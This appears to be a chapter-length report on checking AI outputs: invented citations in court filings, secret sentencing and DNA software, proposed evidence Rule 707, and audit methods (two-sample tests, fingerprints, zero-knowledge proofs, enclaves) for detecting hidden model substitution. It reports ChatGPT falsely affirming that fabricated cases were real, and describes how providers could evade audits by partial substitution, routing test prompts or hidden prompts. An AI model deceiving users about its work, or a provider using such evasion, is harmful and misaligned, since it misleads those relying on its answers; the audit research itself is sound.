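In the best-known case of invented citations, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Searching any legal database for the case names would have exposed the problem in minutes.

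Court decisions invented by AI can persuade a judge who doesn't look them up. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge overseeing part of a California insurance dispute found the authorities cited in a brief persuasive, then looked them up and discovered that at least two didn't exist. The lawyers, who had used Google's Gemini and two specialist legal tools, had to pay about $31,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts found or suspected that a party had relied on AI-invented material. By the end of 2025 it had passed 700 entries worldwide and was growing by several a day. More than half involved people representing themselves. The database can include only cases where somebody noticed the problem, and an opponent or judge notices an invented decision far more easily than a real one that has been misdescribed.

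Judges still hold lawyers responsible for these errors. Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, said in June 2026 that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*. Her division of the court planned no special orders about AI, but by May 2024 more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI.

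### A duty to check what the lawyer can't see

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which predates language models, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that existing law, or a reasonable argument for changing it, supports its legal claims. The lawyer must first make an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties of competence, honesty and supervision to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand a tool's limits, and how much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. A New York City Bar committee has since called for a national AI framework in the profession's model rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

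A lawyer can fully meet this duty for invented citations by looking them up. Catching misread holdings requires reading the decisions, which may take up much of the time the tool saved. Westlaw's answers in the Stanford test averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and each extra claim has to be checked separately.

The duty is harder to meet when the answer omits a precedent. The lawyer can run an ordinary keyword search, preferably through a different company, and read the later decisions that cite the main case. Unlike the patient with a sore back, a lawyer in litigation also has an opponent who is paid to find whatever the answer left out. That helps less if the opponent uses the same tool, and it doesn't help at all with a contract or private advice that no opponent examines before the client relies on it.

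Even a diligent lawyer could not discover that an AI vendor had switched models last week or suppressed a class of citations. Because Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry, a lawyer who searched properly would probably escape sanctions for an omission caused by such a change, though the client could still lose the case. The duty to check therefore assigns blame sensibly for visible errors, but it gives vendors little reason to disclose hidden ones.

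A law firm has more options than a single lawyer. Like the hospital, it can regularly rerun a set of test questions, and it can insist on a contract requiring the vendor to announce changes. This would catch a general decline in quality more reliably than the loss of one obscure precedent.

### A sentencing score with a secret formula

When the state uses software against a defendant, the defendant has the strongest reason to check the software's output but didn't choose it and may have no access to it.

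Eric Loomis was charged in Wisconsin in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending from their record and answers to questions. COMPAS rated Loomis as high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

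Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of the scores because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept the weights of the factors secret. He also objected that the program judged him by the behaviour of groups and took his gender into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the scores, and could argue that other information about him mattered more. The sentencing judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. But the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required sentencing reports to warn them that the formula is secret and that some studies have found racial disparities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

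Defendants benefit from being able to correct the inputs, since a wrong entry in a criminal record could raise the score. But this doesn't let them check whether the formula gives an entry too much weight. A judge who reads the warning knows to be careful, but not in which direction the score might be wrong.

A single defendant also can't check whether a score is correct, because "high risk" describes how often similar people reoffend. Outsiders can check the scores of a large group. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests for more than 7,000 people in Florida. Among those who weren't arrested again, COMPAS had labelled about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. The secrecy of the formula didn't prevent that debate,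 just as Epic's secrecy didn't prevent the Michigan test of its sepsis model.

### DNA software and its source code

TrueAllele, made by the company Cybergenetics, analyses samples that contain DNA from several people. These are often too complicated for an analyst to separate by hand. Its result is a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the data if the suspect contributed / probability of the data if an unrelated person contributed instead

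Suppose the other evidence leaves 1,000 people, including the suspect, equally likely to be the source. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the chance that it was the suspect from 0.1% to about 50%, but a ratio of 100 raises it to only about 9%, so a tenfold error in the ratio could matter a great deal.

Nobody can look up the correct ratio for a crime scene sample, so laboratories test such programs on mixtures they have prepared from known people. Defendants have also asked for the *source code*, the instructions programmers wrote, so their own experts could look for mistakes.

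Courts have disagreed about whether defendants need the source code of programs used as evidence against them. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court reversed an order to disclose the code of TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program. It held that the defence hadn't shown a specific need that outweighed the company's trade secret. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction that relied on TrueAllele, given the published tests of the program. The court also rejected the defence's argument that the code was in effect a witness that the defendant had a constitutional right to confront, noting that TrueAllele's creator, Mark Perlin, had testified and been cross-examined.

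A New Jersey appeals court instead ordered disclosure of the code in *State v. Pickett* (2021), a murder case. Cybergenetics had offered to let a defence expert read it under supervision and take handwritten notes, with liability of $1 million if the material leaked. Perlin also argued that reading the code was impractical because its 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years at ten lines an hour. The court set more workable terms, under a protective order that barred the experts from sharing the code. It reasoned that even if a scientific method is sound, the program may carry it out incorrectly.

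The reasoning in *Pickett* is stronger. Tests on known mixtures measure how often the program goes wrong under the conditions tested, and for most purposes they are more informative than reading the code. But they can miss a fault that appears only in unusual samples. In 2015 the makers of STRmix, a competing program, acknowledged coding errors that had affected 60 criminal cases in Queensland, Australia.

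Comparing programs can also help people check their results. In a New York murder case against Oral Hillary, TrueAllele's analysis was inconclusive, while STRmix linked Hillary to a sample. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory hadn't validated the program for its own use, and Hillary was acquitted in 2016. The disagreement gave the defence a reason to ask which program was right, though it didn't settle the question.

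### A hidden step in New York's program

In *Loomis* and the TrueAllele cases, the companies kept their methods secret, but nobody showed that they had secretly altered a defendant's result. A dispute over New York City's own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, came closer to being an example of secretly shaped results.

In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge, ordered the city's laboratory to give the program's code to the defence in *United States v. Johnson*. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that discarded data from some DNA locations under certain conditions. The laboratory had added the function after it first validated the program, and the published description of the method didn't mention it. Users might not have known when the program discarded data. The laboratory said the change was minor and the program was reliable.

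There is no sign that the laboratory meant to harm defendants, and discarding the data could move a result in either direction. But the published tests covered a somewhat different program from the one that produced the evidence, and a defendant could learn this only from the code. A provider that changes a language model after publishing its test results creates the same problem.

### Trade secrets and the right to contest evidence

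Companies argue that disclosure could destroy the value of code that took years to write, and that a defence expert might work for a competitor. A leak can't be undone. If courts routinely ordered disclosure, some companies might stop selling to crime laboratories. That would hurt defendants too, because good DNA software also clears innocent people.

Critics of trade secrecy in criminal cases argue that a defendant facing prison has more at stake than the company, and that courts already know how to protect secrets. Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that companies shouldn't have a special privilege to withhold trade secrets in these cases. Civil courts regularly order businesses to show confidential material to their opponents, even direct competitors, under protective orders.

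Protective orders answer most of the commercial objection, but a judge can later lift them. Judge Caproni lifted hers in 2017 at ProPublica's request, and the program's code became public. The program belonged to a public laboratory that had already replaced it, so a private company with a current product would have a better argument for keeping the order in place.

As with a provider's filters, the case for secrecy is much weaker when a defendant asks only what happened to one output, such as whether the program discarded data from two locations.

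### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires expert witnesses in federal court to show that their methods are reliable, so an expert who relies on AI has to defend it. The law is less clear when a non-expert presents the output. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. According to the abstract quoted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), no evidence rule squarely prevents this.

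The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap by applying the expert standard to "machine-generated" evidence. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) reports that most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Justice Department said the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already covered such evidence, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

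In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal but didn't send it forward. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" and would require advance notice to the other side. The party offering the output would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. That proof would ordinarily have to come from an expert, although a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude it, unless an expert can explain the training and show a low error rate in tests.

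Furman's report includes a draft note listing what judges should consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system, for example through research licences
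- whether the opposing party has been told enough about how and why the system works

The third item covers repeatability and part of provenance, as those terms were used for the patient and the chatbot. It would give parties that want to use AI output a reason to choose systems that keep good records.

The draft is far from becoming law. The committee that oversees all the federal rules agreed in June to take no action on it for now. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) reports that the advisory committee opened its 15 October meeting with a panel on deepfakes, which raise the separate problem of whether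 a recording is genuine.

Even if the courts adopted the draft, a party could struggle to apply it to a language model that a provider runs and keeps changing. The note doesn't mention system prompts, routing or silent interventions. A prosecutor might show that a model performed well in tests in March, but the defendant would want to know whether the same model, under the same instructions, produced the output in June. Unless the provider had kept a record, neither side's expert could say.

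## Testing from outside which model is answering

Even without a provider's records, an expert can test a service by sending it requests and studying the answers. One answer proves little because a model picks each token partly at random, but many answers reveal patterns that differ between models. When Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47. A customer who pays for Claude Sonnet 5 but keeps getting 42 has reason to suspect model substitution.

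A provider may substitute a smaller model, an older version, or a *quantised* copy, which stores each weight less precisely and so needs less hardware. Researchers have built statistical tests to detect all three.

### The problem stated formally

For a request x, let P(y | x) be the probability that the genuine model gives the answer y, and Q(y | x) the probability that the service does. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe the auditor's task as a choice between two hypotheses:

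honest service: Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every request x

substitution: Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x) for some requests x

The auditor can't see these probabilities, so they have to work from samples. Black-box access is enough to collect answers from the service. The auditor also needs a *reference*, a source of answers they trust to come from the genuine model.

A test's *false alarm rate* is how often it flags an honest service, and its *power* is how often it catches a dishonest one. Auditors usually accept a false alarm rate of 1% or 5%, then try to get the most power from the requests they can afford.

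### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test, a standard way to judge whether two sets of data come from the same source:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, and collect an average of ten answers to each from the service and ten from the reference.
2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
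3. Calculate the discrepancy: the average match within the service's answers, plus the average match within the reference's answers, minus twice the average match between the two sets.
4. Shuffle all the answers into two random piles, recalculate the discrepancy, and repeat many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a discrepancy as large as the real one, conclude that the two sources differ.

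Suppose that, when asked for a random number, the genuine model returns 47 80% of the time and 42 otherwise, while the service always returns 42. Two genuine answers match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), two of the service's answers always match, and a genuine answer matches one of the service's 20% of the time. The discrepancy is 0.68 + 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.28. If the service ran the genuine model, the discrepancy would be 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.68 = 0.

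In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantised copies of a model and watermarked copies, whose word choices carry a hidden statistical mark. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a company's service for one of four Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The tests had a 1% false alarm rate, so 31 endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and some endpoints differed from the published weights as much as a different model would.

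The test can't show why an endpoint differs. The company may have quantised the model to save money or made a mistake in its software. The results also describe services as they were in 2024. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses his connection to the company, and two other companies' endpoints also passed every test.

### Ordinary questions, asked once

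A provider might notice a customer sending the same prompt ten times and answer with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, make an audit harder to spot by sending 100 prompts from real conversations, once each. The auditor also runs the reference model 100 times on every prompt. The auditor scores each answer based on how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens its words tend to fall, then finds where the service's answer ranks among the 100 reference answers.

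If the service runs the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that ranking, so about ten of the 100 answers should fall in each tenth. If it runs something else, the ranks tend to cluster, and a standard test for uneven spread detects this.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every possible share of substituted requests, from none to all. On ordinary conversations, the results were:

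| What the service secretly used | Average power |
|---|---|
| The genuine model with a hidden jailbreaking prompt | 0.86–0.90 |
| A copy quantised to 4 bits per weight | 0.39–0.64 |
| A copy quantised to 8 bits per weight | 0.05–0.13 |

The first row is encouraging because the test detected a hidden system prompt that the auditor couldn't read. But a jailbreaking prompt, which makes a model ignore its safety rules, can change the style of nearly every answer. The hospital's rule about stocked medicines wouldn't affect most ordinary conversations, so the test would probably miss it.

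The test detected some 8-bit copies no more often than its 5% false alarm rate. That may matter little to users, because such copies often perform almost as well as the original. Cai and colleagues found that an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, against 78.2% for the full version. The smaller Llama 3 8B lost more, falling from 20.4% to 15.2% on a set of mathematics problems.

Trivial differences can also set off a test. On one service for the Mistral model, Gao and colleagues' test reported a difference every time, while the rank-based test did so 19% of the time. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, Gao and colleagues' test reported a difference 21% of the time.

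### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Bruckner developed a cheap way to check which model is answering, based on its random choices. He asked 165 models for random numbers, colours, animals, cities and other items, using ten tasks in each of four languages. The roughly 326,000 responses cost $34. A model's fingerprint is how often it gives each answer. An auditor measures the distance between the service's fingerprint and the reference model's, and accepts the service's claim about which model it runs if the distance is below a threshold.

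The method rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors when it used all 40 combinations of task and language and the threshold was set to make the two error rates equal. The error rate was 9.5% with 240 requests and 10.6% with about 120.

These rates are good for a test that costs a few cents at most, but they don't justify accusing a service on this test alone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services are fake. An auditor with a 7.3% error rate would catch about 46 of them and also flag about 69 genuine services, so most of the flags would be wrong. A flagged service needs a second, more demanding test.

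The error rates come from comparing two halves of the same model's answers. When Bruckner compared the same model at different companies, 10 of 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. He lists innocent explanations, such as updated weights or quantisation that the model's developer had approved. The method also excludes models whose hidden reasoning customers can't switch off, including OpenAI's o-series and some flagship chat models, because reasoning before answering changes which word comes out.

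### Evasion and honest variation

A dishonest provider may escape detection by replacing only some of the answers. When an 8-bit copy of the model wrote 20% of the answers in Cai and colleagues' experiment, the two-sample test flagged the service about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Text classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to tell quantised models from the originals were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model what it is reveals at most the name of its family, and the provider can use a system prompt to instruct it to give another name.

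Honest services' outputs also vary. Cai and colleagues set several services to always choose the likeliest token, which should remove the randomness, and sent them 100 questions. The answers never exactly matched those from the same models run locally, probably because of differences in chips and software. A model's token probabilities are stronger evidence than its text, but providers rarely return all of them. Cai and colleagues conclude that no text-based test is reliable against a determined provider, and they suggest using hardware that can attest to which model ran.

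*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that copes better with legitimate differences between providers. The paper points out that providers choose their own temperature (how random the answers are), repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. When Gao's and Zhu's tests were recalibrated to tolerate such choices, neither ever detected a service that used a different model for 10% of 200 requests.

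The researchers' own method distinguishes an honest provider's settings, which shift all the answers together, from partial substitution, which adds a few odd ones. It scores how surprising each answer would be coming from the genuine model, adjusts the assumed temperature until the batch as a whole looks normal, and counts the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests, it caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services the researchers classed as honest. An audit cost less than 16 cents, not counting a few minutes of graphics chip time.

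On long answers, the method almost always failed to detect when one version of the previous Qwen release was substituted for the current one, even when the older model wrote a quarter of the answers. The researchers classed services as honest largely by what the companies disclosed, so a low false alarm rate doesn't rule out a substitution that nobody has found. They also work for a company, TokenRhythm, and compared their method with their own adaptations of the rival tests.

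### How many requests it takes

If a provider substitutes a share *s* of requests at random, and the auditor recognises a share *r* of the substituted answers, then the chance of catching at least one in *n* requests is

chance = 1 − (1 − s × r)ⁿ

The table gives the number of requests needed for a 95% chance.

| Share of requests substituted | If the auditor recognises every substitution | If the auditor recognises half |
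|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.03% | 9,985 | 19,971 |

The last row uses the share of traffic that Anthropic expected its silent safeguard on Claude Fable 5 to affect. An auditor may be able to afford the 9,985 requests, but must also avoid mistaking genuine answers for substituted ones. About three of the answers would be substituted. If only one genuine answer in 1,000 looked suspicious, there would also be about ten false suspicions. To treat a single suspicious answer as proof while keeping the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the auditor could misjudge no more than about one genuine answer in 200,000.

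*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) derives a close approximation to this formula and identifies when it fails. Halving the share of requests answered by the substitute quadruples the number of requests needed to detect it, unless the substitute sometimes gives answers that the genuine model almost never would. In that case, the number roughly doubles.

They tested this on 17 models by asking for random numbers and strings. For a typical pair of clearly different models, it took about 8 requests to tell an honest service from one that substituted the other model 40% of the time, and about 64 when the substitution rate was 5%. But 54 of the 272 possible pairs were too alike to include. Many of these were close relatives, which are also natural choices for a provider that wants a cheaper substitute.

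All of this assumes that substitution is random. Zhu and colleagues write the chance of substitution as q(x) because it can depend on the request, x. Suppose the hospital's provider sends only questions about painkillers to a cheaper model. If none of the auditor's prompts concerns painkillers, q(x) is zero for all of them, and 300,000 requests will reveal no more than 300. Questions about random numbers are particularly unsuitable here. If the auditor asks only about painkillers, the cheaper model writes every answer, so the substitution is much easier to detect.

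An auditor should therefore test a service with the kinds of questions its users ask. The hospital could take these from its chat logs after removing patients' details. An outside auditor would have to guess which subjects the provider treats differently.

### The need for a trusted copy

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model such as Llama and use it as the reference. For a closed model such as Claude, the best reference outsiders have is the provider's own service.

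A provider's official service is a useful reference for testing resellers. *KBF* (2026) describes a test based on facts near the limit of a model's knowledge, which a substitute tends to recall differently. Using official services as references, the test detected all 155 substitutions tried and rejected none of 16 genuine models.

Resellers need testing. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They examined 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint test. On medical exam questions, Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8%, while the resellers' versions scored about 37%. A customer could have found that gap by checking answers for correctness, but only the fingerprint gives a clue to which model was answering. The researchers warn that even a close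 match doesn't prove a model's identity, and that a reseller that passes could later switch models.

None of this tests the original provider. If OpenAI or Anthropic quietly served a cheaper model under the usual name, the reference would change along with the service. An auditor can save answers one month and compare them with later answers to the same prompts, which Gao and colleagues suggest as another use of their test. In the court case imagined earlier, saved answers from March and June could have shown whether the model's behaviour had changed. But the comparison can't reveal a substitution made before the auditor saved the first answers.

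### Marks in reasoning summaries

In October 2026, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, proposed a way to check closed models with the provider's help. It hides a watermark in the reasoning summary:

1. Before launch, a trusted auditor gets access to each model and secretly assigns it a set of tokens, about 30% of the vocabulary.
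2. The auditor trains a small add-on for each model that makes its summaries use those tokens more often.
3. The provider turns on the add-on whenever the model writes a summary.
4. Later, the auditor counts the secret tokens in a published summary and checks whether the count fits the model that the provider claims to be using.

The auditor needs only the summary and the secret key to carry out the last step, so the provider can keep its weights and logs private. With a 1% false alarm rate, the method caught 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics problems and 97.5% on general ones. For the hardest pair of models, it caught 87.4% on general problems. The main experiments used four open models with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial models.

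When the researchers had the summaries rewritten through a second language, detection of the mark on mathematics fell to 79% on average and 57% for the hardest pair. A provider could also train a cheap model to imitate marked summaries, and in the worst case 63% of the imitations passed.

The watermark identifies only the model that wrote the summary, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge. A provider could have the genuine model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. The method is also poorly suited to Anthropic's summaries, which a separate model writes. A watermark from that model would not show which model had advised the patient. To fix this, the provider would have to link the summary to the answer in a way that outsiders could verify.

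### The right model with a slanted answer

A service can pass all these tests and still mislead its users, because the tests only check whether it runs the genuine model, which may itself be slanted. For example, an auditor who compared DeepSeek's R1 service with a downloaded copy could find a perfect match, since the downloaded model avoids political questions too.

Such a test can also miss a system prompt that affects only a few subjects. The hospital's chatbot, for example, could pass as the model named in the contract and still leave out naproxen.

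## Proofs and logs of what ran

Tests on outputs alone can't show whether the original provider has swapped its own model. The provider could settle the question by committing in advance to a model and a system prompt, then proving for each answer that it used them.

### Committing to a prompt without revealing it

A *hash function* turns any text into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one comma in the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Suppose the hospital wants to commit to its system prompt but keep the wording private. It picks a long random number, adds it to the end of the prompt, and publishes

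commitment = Hash(prompt + random number)

In a dispute, the hospital gives the prompt and the random number to a judge, who repeats the calculation. A match shows that the hospital had this exact prompt when it published the commitment. Without the random number, an outsider who suspected that the prompt was "Discuss only medicines in stock" could test the guess by hashing that sentence and seeing whether it matched.

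If a provider keeps the same random number until it edits the prompt, users can also see when the prompt changes. Grok's users would have seen three new hashes in one week of July 2025, without seeing the prompt. Parts that change automatically, such as the date in GPT-5's hidden prompt, need their own hash. Otherwise the prompt would get a new hash every day.

The hospital could still publish the hash of one prompt and run another. To rule this out, it needs evidence tied to the computation itself, which can come from a zero-knowledge proof, secure hardware or spot checks.

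### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the user that the provider did a computation correctly, without revealing the private numbers that went into it, such as the model's weights. It works because checking a calculation can take far less effort than repeating it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. If the provider claims that A × B = C, the user can pick a random column of numbers, v, and test whether

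A × (B × v) = C × v

For grids with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 1,365 times fewer multiplications than calculating A × B in the usual way. A wrong C will almost always fail it, because the provider couldn't know v when it calculated C. Real proof systems use more elaborate versions, in which the provider commits to the grids without showing them, a hash function generates the random numbers, and the provider masks whatever it has to reveal.

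Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

1. The provider spends about 39 minutes computing a commitment to the weights, which then covers about 16 million requests.
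2. The user downloads the commitment (6.5 MB).
3. The provider answers a request as usual, and afterwards a graphics chip produces a proof that the committed weights generated the answer.
4. The user checks the proof (about 19 MB) on an ordinary processor in about 20 seconds.

Producing proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as answering the requests, but proof methods have improved quickly. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. One H100 chip running FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second when it handles 24 requests together. The rate drops to 17 tokens a second for a single request, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, so a full-length request takes about a minute to prove.

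A full-length request is only 1,024 tokens, though. The hidden reasoning behind a short answer can be several times longer than that, so FlashProve couldn't prove many answers from reasoning models. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

The user has to trust the mathematics and the code, but not the provider or its hardware. Anthropic wrote the main security guarantees as Lean proofs, but Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Somebody must also show that the committed weights belong to a model worth using. An evaluator could do this by testing a model and receiving proofs with its answers. Users could then confirm that their own answers came from the same weights.

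Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve proves a simplified, whole-number version of the model's arithmetic. Commercial servers round differently, so an honest provider's answer may occasionally have no valid proof. Song's design works with the servers' own arithmetic and has the provider commit to its hidden prompts and settings as well as the weights.

Song's system proves only a random sample of the work to save effort. By default, it may accept an answer even if just under half of the computation or of the tokens broke the rules. Lowering that tolerance to 10% takes about 6.6 times as much proving. Even then, a provider could change one drug name in a long answer and stay below the limit. The first version also leaves out reasoning summaries and classifiers that run as separate models.

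*Sable* (2026) proves every rounding step exactly, but it doesn't yet hide the weights, so it suits open models better than closed ones.

Companies have begun to sell the idea. Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and said it had made such proofs practical. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review by the IT firm noze, found that Attestable's technical post makes more modest claims. The post calls the benchmarks "alpha results", gives a limit of 16,000 tokens per request, and reports proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. It doesn't name the proof system, and when noze checked, the company had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the tests.

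### Secure hardware

A *secure enclave* is a part of a computer designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside it. The provider publishes hashes of the software, weights and prompt it intends to run. When the enclave starts, it hashes what it has loaded and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hashes before it sends the question.

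Enclaves add far less overhead than zero-knowledge proofs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that enclaves slowed Nvidia's B200 chips by 1–3% with careful configuration and by 30–40% with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the result.

In return, the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has tampered with the machine. Nvidia's older H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its links to other H100s, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Nvidia's white paper on the H100 also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", according to noze. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine,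 which may not worry an ordinary cloud customer much but should worry a user who doubts the provider, because the provider often controls the building.

Google already uses enclaves in its Private AI Compute service. According to noze, Google's systems check each machine against "internal reference values", which outsiders don't have, so they can't repeat the check. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is easier to check because Apple publishes the server software that the hashes correspond to.

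### Why an honest rerun can differ

The simplest spot check is to rerun a request and compare the answers. This often fails even at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always pick the most likely token.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101 after rounding.

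A provider's chips process many users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects how the chips split up long sums, which can slightly change the results. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ.

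Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

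The researchers rewrote the chip's operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the usual software took 26 seconds and their first version took 55. After they improved one component, their version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the usual software.

With this method, an expert who has the same model, software, hardware and request can treat any difference in the answer as a sign that something else changed. But repeatability doesn't make the answer more reliable. The chatbot would also repeat its mistakes, and a slight rewording of the question could still produce different advice.

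### IMMACULATE's spot checks

Auditors can also allow for small numerical differences. *DiFR* reruns a request with the same random choices and measures how far the answers diverge. This method detected 4-bit compression within 300 tokens, but it requires the auditor to have the model's weights.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) instead proposes that the provider reveal a randomly chosen path through the model's calculations. Committing to the calculations took 5.8 milliseconds for a model on which an earlier zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to produce a proof. But each check reveals some of the model's weights, and a provider that keeps its weights private may not accept that.

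Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, describe a system that keeps the weights private:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model.
2. For every request, it saves the scores from which it chose each token and sends the user a hash of them with the answer.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, waits for the answers, and only then asks for proof.
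4. The provider recomputes each answer with the full-precision model, using the same tokens, and proves how far the saved scores are from the recomputed ones.
5. The auditor flags a request if too many of its tokens have a large gap.

The researchers measured the gap as

gap = ½ × the sum of |saved probability − recomputed probability| over all possible next tokens

If the saved scores gave "ibuprofen" 60% and "naproxen" 40%, and the recomputed ones gave 45% and 55%, the gap would be 0.15. For a service that claimed to run Llama 3 70B, the results were:

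| What the service ran | Tokens with a gap above 0.1 | Requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The genuine model | 0.017% | Below 0.001% (estimated) |
| A copy compressed to 8 bits per weight | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% |
| The smaller Llama 3 8B | 11% | 42–99% |

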